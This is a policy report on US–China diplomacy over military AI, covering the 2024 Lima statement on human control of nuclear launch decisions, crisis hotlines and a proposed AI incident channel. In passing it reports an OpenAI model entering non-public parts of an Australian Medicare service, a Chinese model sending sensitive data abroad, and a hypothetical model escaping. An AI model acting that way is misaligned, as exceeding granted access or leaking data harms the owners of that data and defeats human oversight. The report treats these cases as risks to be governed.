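Perhaps nobody raised AI. In 2024 the Pentagon publicised American complaints even when Chinese officials conceded nothing, so Chase would have had an obvious reason to say so if he had pressed his counterparts on AI. A Chinese general had less reason to raise it, since his written instructions probably concerned Taiwan and American patrols.

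Remarks made in December 2024 by Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security, weaken this inference. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) reports Ratner saying that officials had tried to discuss China's military modernisation and been told "we are not going to talk about that". He also said the two sides were not having the conversations they needed about space and cyber risks. The Pentagon's two readouts of policy talks that year mention none of these subjects. American officials had evidently tried to discuss important military matters without recording the attempt in their summaries of the main annual meeting, and the same could have happened with AI.

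Ratner did not list AI among the refused subjects, but an officer ordered not to discuss modernisation would find it hard to say much about AI. A Pentagon report released the same day described the Chinese military's plans for "intelligentized warfare", which depends on expanded use of AI at every level.

Chase, who had led both 2024 rounds, gave a slightly more hopeful account. He said mid-level talks that year had included operational safety, crisis communications and "clarifying discussions around terminology", but did not say which terms. If they included AI terms, this would be the closest officials have come to describing an AI discussion in a defence channel, though the example he gave was cyber activity. He thought it useful to tell the other side in advance how the United States would respond to a particular action.

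There is better evidence that both governments chose to discuss AI outside defence meetings. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department for the Geneva talks of May 2024, but none from the Pentagon. Yet the delegation discussed AI's role in nuclear launch decisions, one of the most military questions about the technology. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the delegation, said in June that the United States did not want autonomous systems "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that China did not agree.

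The United States also wanted a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information on how each side tests and evaluates its systems, according to The Washington Times (2024), which reported Chhabra's comments. Defence officials would know most about both subjects. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, thought AI might be one nuclear-related subject China would discuss, even though it would not talk about limiting its arsenal. The White House had therefore identified military AI as a promising subject for talks and assigned the talks to diplomats and White House staff.

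The timing of later meetings fits this division of labour. Biden and Xi discussed the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, and the policy talks resumed the following January with no recorded mention of AI. In November 2024 the presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and within days Dong turned down Austin's request for a meeting. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI after Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. Hegseth and Dong met the next day, and the published accounts of their meeting do not mention AI.

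Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chinese analysts expected the presidents to discuss communication channels for military AI risks, and perhaps the details of the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026). The presidents agreed on a government dialogue about AI. The defence ministers, Hegseth and Dong, were also in Beijing. China Daily's *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two weeks later a Chinese spokesman, Jiang Bin, said only that the ministers had discussed military ties and matters of mutual concern.

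The simplest reading is that both governments treated AI as a matter for presidents and the civilian officials closest to them, while defence officials kept to their usual subjects. Defence officials may still have asked each other a few questions about AI, or refused to answer them. A participant's account or a published work plan could show whether that happened.

### What each side said it wanted

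Smith gave the Pentagon's view of the relationship on 28 July 2026, at a Chinese embassy reception in Washington for the 99th anniversary of the Chinese military's founding. He called military ties "stronger than [they have] been in years" and said Hegseth was repairing a "once-broken" channel. He cited regular contacts as evidence: attachés, his annual meetings with Ye, Hegseth's discussions with Dong, and meetings between Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Chinese diplomats. Colby had received Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon five days before the reception, according to Robson.

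Smith did not mention AI or nuclear, space or cyber risks. He judged the relationship by how often the two sides met and how respectfully they spoke, whereas Ratner had looked at which subjects Chinese officers would discuss and considered it inadequate. Smith was speaking at a reception, where complaints would be out of place, so his silence does not mean the refusals Ratner described have ended. The repair he credited to Hegseth had begun earlier, since the two militaries held two rounds of policy talks in 2024.

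American language had softened a good deal since the September 2024 round. Clark (2024) reported in *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China* that, after that round, a senior defence official called China the only competitor with the intent and, increasingly, the ability to overturn the international order in the Indo-Pacific. Smith spoke instead of "a decent peace, fair trade, and respectful relations", and wanted communication to continue "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

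American officials mostly want contact that continues through disputes, while Chinese officials want it to reflect, and help to secure, American restraint in those disputes. In January 2024 Chinese officials wanted the United States to reduce its military operations in the South China Sea. In Kuala Lumpur Dong called for more policy-level dialogue to "enhance trust and dispel uncertainty", according to the Chinese readout quoted by Taipei Times (2025). At the July reception Ambassador Xie Feng named four red lines that Washington should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development.

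In *Remarks by Chinese Ambassador to the United States Xie Feng*, Xie (2026) discussed AI as a matter of economic growth and world governance, and invited the United States to join a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China had initiated. He did not connect AI with the two militaries, although he was speaking to officers and defence officials.

Both sides also say they want "strategic stability". In the December 2025 readout, the Pentagon linked the term to military communication and de-escalation. Since May 2026, Chinese officials have spoken of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association noted that this phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. An American officer could use it to discuss how AI affects warning systems or the survival of nuclear forces, while a Chinese officer could use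 it to object to arms sales to Taiwan or limits on advanced chips.

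## The leaders' statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese presidents have gone further in public than their defence officials. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and both governments then reported that the two men saw "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Leaders of the two countries returned to the subject of human control at two summits in 2026, in broader but less precise wording.

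### How the Lima statement came about

Most public information about the negotiations comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Biden and Xi had last met at Woodside, California, a year and a day before Lima, so the negotiations must have begun around the time of the Woodside meeting or earlier.

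The newspaper story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about wanting an emergency channel for AI. They authorised the talks held in Geneva the following May. Sullivan believed that they were sincere but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Four people at the Geneva meeting told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. China still had not accepted the principle in June, according to Chhabra, and in September it declined to sign the Seoul summit's text on military AI.

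Sullivan gives two reasons for this reluctance. The first is that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Both are an American negotiator's interpretation of Chinese motives, and no Chinese negotiator appears to have published an account to compare with his.

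It is also unclear why China changed its position between September and November. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had shifted, he replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*).

At the same briefing he said the statement was meant to address a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he considered a simple principle a good place to start. He called the statement a step in nuclear risk reduction, as distinct from arms control. He did not predict further steps, and said Donald Trump's incoming team had given no assurance that it would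 honour the agreement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Sullivan saw a need for significant work through military channels to fill in the details.

### Comparing the readouts

The presidents did not sign a joint document. Their agreement consists of similar sentences in separate readouts.

In the American version (White House, 2024), the sentence on nuclear weapons is in a paragraph about AI. It comes after a sentence on AI risks, safety and international cooperation, and before one saying that both leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

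China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts on 17 November, Beijing time. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), posted at 08:28, has the same nuclear wording but omits developing military AI prudently and the reference to AI risks and safety. Its only other points on AI are cooperation and "AI for good for all". The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), issued by the ministry's spokesperson at 12:04, includes both omitted points and lists them, with the nuclear sentence, among the "common understandings" reached at the meeting.

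The nuclear line came at the very end of the main part of the Chinese readout, and the Lowy Institute suggested that this might reflect Beijing's reluctance. It may, but a sentence's position is weak evidence, and the spokesperson later gave the line more prominence. By midday in Beijing, the two governments' texts on AI matched almost point for point. Such a close match is unusual for the two countries and makes Lima the best documented of their statements on human control.

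### What the sentence covers

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI. Sullivan described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, and its place in the readouts supports that reading, but its wording would also rule out a simple device that fired missiles whenever it sensed an explosion. The leaders affirmed a "need" but did not promise any action. The verb "maintain" implies that people already have control, so neither military had to change anything.

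The sentence also does not specify which human must be in control. Control by a president would satisfy it, as would control by a submarine captain authorized to fire if contact with the capital is lost.

The statement's most important limit is that it covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. Many other steps lie between a sensor reading and a nuclear explosion, and software could take over several of them while humans kept control of that decision.

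Early warning comes before the decision to use a weapon, so on a literal reading of the Lima statement, a program could examine satellite and radar data and report an attack with no human check. The statement could be read more broadly if "control" requires a leader to understand the situation. The American experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue defined meaningful control that way, but neither government adopted their definition at Lima. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a wider pledge in 2022, which also covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out. American negotiators therefore had stronger language available. They may have left it out because China objected or because a short sentence was easier to agree on, but the public record does not show which.

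The literal wording also doesn't cover advice to leaders. Software could estimate how many missiles would survive a first strike, rank the possible responses and recommend one. The leader would still choose, but if the program showed only two options and left out the choice to wait, it would strongly influence the outcome.

Target selection is harder to classify. Deciding to use a weapon arguably includes deciding what to use it on, since striking a remote airfield is a different act from striking a city. On that reading, a person must at least approve the targets. But planners prepare target lists long before a crisis, and software could draw one up years in advance for a leader to approve as a whole in a few minutes.

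The sentence would allow a delivery vehicle to steer itself as long as a person has ordered the attack. It would also allow an uncrewed submarine to carry nuclear weapons on patrol, because carrying them is not using them. It would exclude a vehicle that lost contact with its base and decided on its own whether war had begun and whether to fire.

The leaders' statements do not cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces. An AI system could choose a missile silo or a command bunker as a target and hit it with a conventional warhead, and the country under attack might still face the "use it or lose it" dilemma. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang have proposed a rule that would close part of this gap by barring AI from starting an attack on the other side's nuclear command networks.

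Some press accounts make the agreement sound much broader than it is. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes it as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would include early warning and communications. Chinese experts do not read it that way. Tsinghua CISS still wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, which would be unnecessary if the Lima agreement had already excluded AI from those systems.

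### A mistaken launch that complies with the sentence

Suppose a nuclear power is in a crisis with a rival, and its satellites detect eight hot spots near the rival's missile bases. The hot spots are fuel fires, but the software that sorts the satellite data labels them as missile launches with 97 per cent confidence. Another program checks the radar data. Because its designers made it start from the satellite program's results, it repeats the error and appears to confirm it.

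The duty officer cannot interpret the raw images in the two minutes available and passes on the warning. Decision-support software calculates that the first warheads will land in 20 minutes and ranks immediate retaliation first. The president asks whether the system is sure, hears "97 per cent" and orders a launch. Officers check that the order is genuine and fire the missiles.

This sequence does not break the Lima sentence, because a person made the decision and could have refused, and no software could launch anything. The design would have broken it if, for example, a program sent the launch order itself when the president did not answer within ten minutes.

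The confidence figure was also less informative than it seemed. Suppose the software detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises one false alarm a year. In a calm week, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a one in 2,000 chance of being real. If the president already believes there is a one in ten chance of an attack that week, the same alarm appears about 85 per cent likely to be real. Most of the difference comes from how likely the president thought an attack was before the alarm. Human control is a useful safeguard here only if someone has the time and independent evidence to question the alarm.

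A wider pledge requiring a person to check the original sensor data might have prevented this launch, because an analyst could have recognised a fuel fire. It would not be a guarantee, since older warning systems also produced false alarms with people watching them.

### The wording at the 2026 summits

For more than a year the Lima statement led to very little. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. He says this changed in the weeks before the May 2026 Beijing summit, when the release of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

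When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the Chinese readout, as quoted by Lonergan, stated that "AI must be kept under human control". It also called on the two countries to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The passages Lonergan quotes from the American readout are about setting up the dialogue and the AI incident channel, and have no equivalent line on human control.

The September Chinese wording repeats the phrase "human control" from Lima, where the leaders applied it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new wording covers all AI, military and civilian, and does not specify any decision that a person must make. An official could cite it against an autonomous missile or a faulty chatbot, but could not easily show that either violated it.

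The Chinese phrase may also have a political meaning. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. So for some Chinese officials, keeping AI under human control could include keeping it under the party's control. American negotiators did not mean this in 2024.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that does not mention AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

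An earlier version of the same report, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), appeared on the Chinese armed forces' English-language website 46 minutes before the later one. It has "safety risks" where the later version has "security risks", but this may be only a matter of translation, since one Chinese word covers both meanings. Neither version mentions military decisions. Both attribute the line on human control to Xi alone, although they use the words "the two sides agreed" about a plan for improving relations.

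The American claim of a military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes him on the subject three times, and the quotations do not mean the same thing:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." This would cover every military use of AI, however small.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This leaves minor actions to software.
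- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This requires a person at the start of an operation and leaves open what happens afterwards.

Many navies have defensive guns on their warships that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. Such a gun breaks a rule that people must be involved in "any" military decision, but shooting down one missile is hardly a major military action. A general could also order an invasion and send 5,000 drones to find and attack targets on their own. That operation would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched it.

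In the broadest version, Trump promised a human role in every military decision. That would also conflict with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would have to rewrite its rules. There was no sign of that by the end of November, so Bessent was probably describing a general principle in loose terms.

The word "involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in Lima. A person who sets a drone's search area is involved in what the drone does next but may have no control over it.

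| Summit | American account | Chinese account | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent development of military AI | The same nuclear wording; prudence on military AI added a few hours later | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Continued dialogue on risks and benefits; AI "must be kept under human control" | On the dialogue, but not on human control |
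| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | Xi: AI should always remain under human control | Only on the general idea |

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's claim by early December 2026, and no published White House text seems to contain his wording. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported. Xi may well have accepted the principle during their talks, because it is close to what Chinese diplomats already say about autonomous weapons. But outsiders can be confident only that Xi endorsed human control of AI in general, because the only source for the specific limit on military action is one American official.

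### The value of a promise that nobody can check

Critics can object that a government planning to break its word would make such statements as readily as an honest one. Sullivan's remarks support part of this objection. He saw no imminent risk of AI taking over launch decisions, so at Lima each president promised to continue what he was already doing. Few leaders would want to give that power to a machine.

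Neither side could detect a violation. An American visitor to a Chinese command post might see an officer at a launch console but could not tell whether a hidden program could send the order without that officer. China would never allow the visit anyway.

Similar promises have a poor record of calming relations. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the leaders of the five nuclear powers affirmed in January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought, and that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Russia did not break the literal promise, but its leaders still made nuclear threats.

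A vague pledge can also do some harm if the public mistakes it for a strong one. People who believe that AI is already excluded from nuclear command have little reason to ask who checks the warning software.

The main reply is that agreeing to the Lima sentence had drawbacks for China, which risked irritating Russia and gave the United States something it had wanted for over a year. Governments do not usually take that long to agree to words they consider meaningless. This is reasonable, but it depends on Sullivan's account, and Chinese officials might have delayed simply to get something in return.

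The Lima promise also has more content than critics allow, because a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders could be tempted to break it by building a system that retaliates automatically after they are dead. Xi has publicly endorsed a principle that rules out such a system, so a general who proposed one would be contradicting his commander-in-chief. Other governments can also quote the statement back to Beijing or Washington. These effects are plausible, but there is no public case of a military dropping a project because of the promise.

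Sullivan also argues that the statement made later talks possible. He has called it "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could do something about AI together. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* offers some support, reporting that people in the AI industry advised the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on particular risks and cited the nuclear agreement as a model.

The sequence of events gives less reason to think that the Lima statement caused the later talks. VOV World (2024) reported after Lima that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the official AI talks modest, and Malay Mail (2026) found in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed the nuclear agreement. The dialogue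 then revived because of Mythos, a civilian model with unusual hacking abilities, and officials might have started it even if Biden and Xi had said nothing in Lima. The statement gave them a useful precedent and a phrase to reuse, but it did not cause the talks.

The 2026 texts also moved towards broader language and did not define control. A real foundation would have led to more precise wording, perhaps on whether a person must confirm an early-warning alert or which parts of nuclear command should remain free of AI. The detailed work that Sullivan reportedly expected from military channels has not appeared in public.

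The two governments could make the pledge more informative, without letting inspectors in, by each publishing which steps between a sensor alert and a launch order require a person's approval. The other side still could not verify the list, but a detailed false statement is riskier than a vague one because a leaked manual or a defecting officer could disprove it.

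## Crisis hotlines and the AI incident channel

When an armed drone strays towards a rival's warship, its government has to get a message to the other side quickly, and statements about human control are of little use. The US and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence departments have had one since 2008. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add the AI incident channel. The best-known failures on the older lines occurred because the Chinese side did not take American calls, and had little to do with equipment.

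### How a hotline call works

A call goes through eight steps and can fail at any of them.

1. Detection: a ship, a radar station or a company notices something wrong and reports it upwards. Early reports usually describe the damage but not the cause.
2. Decision to call: someone senior decides whether the rival should hear about it and how much to disclose. An official who expects to know more in an hour has a reason to wait.
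3. Request: staff contact the duty office at the other end and explain who wants to speak to whom, and usually about what.
4. Acceptance: the other government decides whether to take the call and who should take it.
5. Connection: technicians on both sides link their secure equipment and check that it works.
6. Translation: interpreters usually speak after each passage, which roughly doubles the length of the conversation.
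7. Authority to answer: the person on the line can listen to anything, but can promise only what superiors have approved.
8. Record: each side writes down what it heard. Without an agreed text, two honest note-takers can later disagree about what somebody promised.

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 largely avoided the problem of refused calls because it carried written messages, which arrived whether or not the other side wanted to talk. The recipient might not reply but would still have the warning. The US–China lines were set up for conversations, so a government that refuses a call does not get the information.

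### The US–China lines

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up a line between their offices, and their governments signed the agreement the following April. The two men used it in May 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton tried to call Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call until 14 May.

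In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing.

The defence departments signed an agreement in February 2008 to set up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates used it that April to speak to Liang Guanglie, the Chinese defence minister. The link connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry, so an American secretary who needs a quick decision reaches a minister who must refer the matter to the Central Military Commission. In September 2015 the two militaries added written rules for using the link to notify each other of a crisis.

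These agreements did not make Chinese officials more willing to answer. Kurt Campbell, then Joe Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that theatre commanders should talk, and two regional commanders, Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan, spoke by video about ten months later, in September 2024. Two commanders who have already spoken may find it easier to do so again. But the call was scheduled, so it does not show whether Wu could have answered an unexpected one at night, or said anything useful without asking Beijing first.

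### The unanswered call of February 2023

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace near Alaska. It drifted across Canada and the United States until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon's spokesman, Patrick Ryder, said the department immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, but the Chinese side declined.

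Ryder argued that the two militaries most need to talk at such moments. Tan Kefei, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against a civilian airship. The Chinese government said the balloon was doing weather research and had blown off course.

The Pentagon sees a hotline as a safety measure that should work regardless of who is to blame. Tan treated the call as a form of cooperation that the Americans had forfeited by opening fire. American officials have also heard Chinese counterparts compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On this view, a reliable hotline would make the US military more willing to operate close to China.

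The timing weakens the American complaint a little. The Pentagon asked for the call after it shot the balloon down, so Wei could no longer influence that decision. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had also spoken to the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi the day before, so the two governments were still in contact. But on a call, each side could still have learned whether to expect further military action.

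The balloon is also a useful comparison for an AI accident, because it carried no crew and China blamed an unintended change of course. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said later that year that it was a spy balloon but had gathered no intelligence. He also said high winds might have pushed it off its route, so China's account of the route may have been partly true. Wei could have given that account directly to Austin, but his government declined the call.

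### Lines between other rivals

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since 1971, and their staffs normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. The line was less useful in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that crashed in Pakistan. India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India first blamed a technical malfunction, but an inquiry found that officers had not followed procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. North and South Korea also have military lines, but North Korea stopped answering routine calls in April 2023. No public account suggests that officers have discussed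 AI on any of these lines.

### The AI incident channel

The American proposal became public on 20 September 2026. After talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) contrasts this with the Chinese account, which mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), China had not yet said whether it accepted the idea, and the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

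Within a week both governments had announced an agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, in which the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the White House also promised a "bilateral communication channel", but used the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

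*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. The Chinese text does not explain it either. In an interview on 3 October, a week after the announcement, Bessent still described a notification process as something he planned to propose, and said he thought Beijing would agree to it, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). He may have recorded the interview before the summit, or he may have meant the detailed procedure. If he meant the procedure, the presidents had approved a channel before anyone had settled how it would work.

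Bessent has described the channel's purpose mainly in terms of civilian technology. He repeated to Axios the dangers he had listed for CNBC and added biological threats from private groups. He also described a recent case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In his view, the episode helped show Chinese officials how powerful their own openly available models were. The Straits Times reports that in November he described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

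His descriptions of the channel's scope differ slightly. In September he referred to incidents that could affect national security, whoever caused them. By November, according to EconoTimes, he meant a serious incident involving models from a government's own country. The difference matters in the Kimi case. A leak of sensitive Chinese data could affect China's national security, so it might fit the September description. Under the November description, China would have to report the leak because Kimi is a Chinese model, but few governments would volunteer to tell the United States that an American company had received their secrets.

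The two governments may also disagree about which harms are serious. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that opponents could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Chinese officials might therefore want an alert when an American model produces political material that spreads in China, while American officials would probably consider it free speech. A short list of agreed examples would reduce this problem, even without a full definition.

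Neither government has said who will staff the channel. Finance officials negotiated it, but the Treasury would be an unusual place for a duty desk that has to recognise a software failure at night. The desk would need night staff because 3 p.m. in Beijing is 2 a.m. in Washington in winter. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and Russia inherited from the Cold War, are one model, since their trained staff handle messages routinely. An AI desk would also need quick access to technical experts, many of whom work for private companies.

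Companies would often learn of an incident before their governments did. Shoker and colleagues note that most developers of large AI models are outside government, and that many confidence-building measures therefore need their participation. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Information Age reported in November that Australia's government did not hear about it until September. A US–China channel would not shorten a delay like that unless American and Chinese companies had to report serious incidents to their own governments promptly.

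Public statements also do not explain whether a government that receives an alert must acknowledge it, share information, take precautions or do anything at all. The Cold War accident codes of 1976 were clearer because they specified which messages required an urgent response. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have neither shared criteria for sending a notice nor a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

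An alert could also harm the country that sends it. If Chinese officials warned that one of their models had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, American intelligence agencies would learn about the flaw and might exploit it. The sender would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of preventing a misunderstanding. This choice would be easier if the two sides agreed on a form that listed the time, the effects and the systems at risk, but not the technical cause.

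It is also unknown whether the armed forces will be connected to the channel. The Chinese text lists the AI channel seventh of eight points and mentions military crisis communication in a separate paragraph after the list. This suggests the negotiators treated AI incidents and military crises separately. The layout of a press statement is weak evidence, though, and officials could still arrange for a duty desk to pass urgent messages to the military.

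The channel's narrow purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to accept. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An agreement to send warnings does not restrict what either country builds, so it is compatible with both positions.

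### The memorandum on crisis communication

At the same summit, the two militaries promised to finish a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says they had agreed to sign it, so officials evidently had a specific document in mind. ABC News found that the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail, and neither government has published a draft.

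The militaries already had the 2008 agreement on their telephone link and the 2015 rules on crisis notification. A new memorandum would be most useful if it dealt with the steps that have failed before. For example, it could require a duty officer to accept a written warning even when political leaders do not want to talk, or it could connect theatre commands directly. A written procedure would also help new officers take over from the many Chinese generals who have lost their posts. In the ABC News report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable.

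The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group was the obvious place to negotiate the memorandum when it met in early November. The memorandum does not appear in the U.S. Department of War's account of the meeting or in the Chinese defence ministry's statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

By mid-November the two sides were still negotiating. According to a South China Morning Post report summarised in the Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), unnamed sources said that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. The summary does not explain what the Americans disagreed about. An American delay would reverse the usual pattern, in which Americans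 ask for crisis links and Chinese officials hesitate. The account needs some caution because the sources, if Chinese, would have a reason to blame Washington.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Ng reported. No public account of the summit mentions a signing, and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions neither the memorandum nor the AI incident channel. The memorandum therefore appears to have still been unsigned in early December, ten weeks after the promise to conclude it as soon as possible. The presidents' planned meeting in Miami in mid-December would be the next obvious occasion to sign it.

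### An invented collision, minute by minute

The following case and its times are invented. After a software update, an American uncrewed vessel in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese frigate for the supply ship it is supposed to come alongside, and it rams the frigate. Three more American vessels with the same software are 10 nautical miles away and heading for the frigate at 30 knots. The frigate's captain has 20 minutes before they arrive.

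| Minutes after the collision | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vessel hits the frigate and injures several sailors |
| 4 | American operators ashore notice a damage alarm |
| 9 | The operators check their log and find that nobody ordered the vessel to approach the frigate |
| 20 | The other three vessels reach the frigate, unless someone stops them |
| 35 | The US secretary of war approves a call, and staff send a request to Beijing |
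| 95 | The Chinese defence minister comes on the line |
| 115 | The conversation ends, and the minister promises to report to the Central Military Commission |
| 360 | Engineers recover the vessel's data |
| 4,320 (three days) | Engineers reproduce the fault and establish the cause |

The secretary gets an answer 95 minutes after the collision, while the engineers need about three days to find the cause. But the captain has to decide whether to fire on the other vessels 20 minutes after the collision, so the answer comes too late to help. An hour between request and conversation is also optimistic. Clinton waited a week in 1999, and Austin never got his call in 2023.

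After nine minutes the Americans know that nobody ordered the collision, and it is useful to say so even before they know the cause. They should avoid guessing why it happened, because an early explanation may turn out to be wrong, as India's did in 2022. They can send a second message when the engineers have finished.

A prepared message would be much faster than a ministerial call. Suppose the two militaries had agreed on a code meaning "one of our uncrewed vessels has acted without orders", which duty officers could send and receive without asking a minister. The message might leave at minute 10, reach China's Southern Theatre Command at minute 12 and the frigate at minute 17. The captain would then have three minutes to act on it.

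The captain might not believe the message, since an attacker could send the same one to gain time. The American operators can make it more credible by ordering the other three vessels to stop, which the frigate could see on radar within a minute or two. If the software fault prevents those vessels from stopping, the operators could tell the Chinese side that they have lost control and will not object if the frigate disables the vessels. A commander would need advance permission to make that offer, because no official in Washington could approve it in time.

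The example also shows a problem with a separate channel for AI incidents. At minute 10 the operators do not know whether the software failed, the steering broke or an intruder took control. If the channel is only for confirmed AI failures, they cannot use it until the third day. The two governments could solve this by allowing alerts based on suspicion. They could also send the first warning of any military accident over a military line, whatever its cause, and use the AI channel later to explain the fault and warn about other systems that share it.

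## Safety rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and whether they cover uncrewed systems

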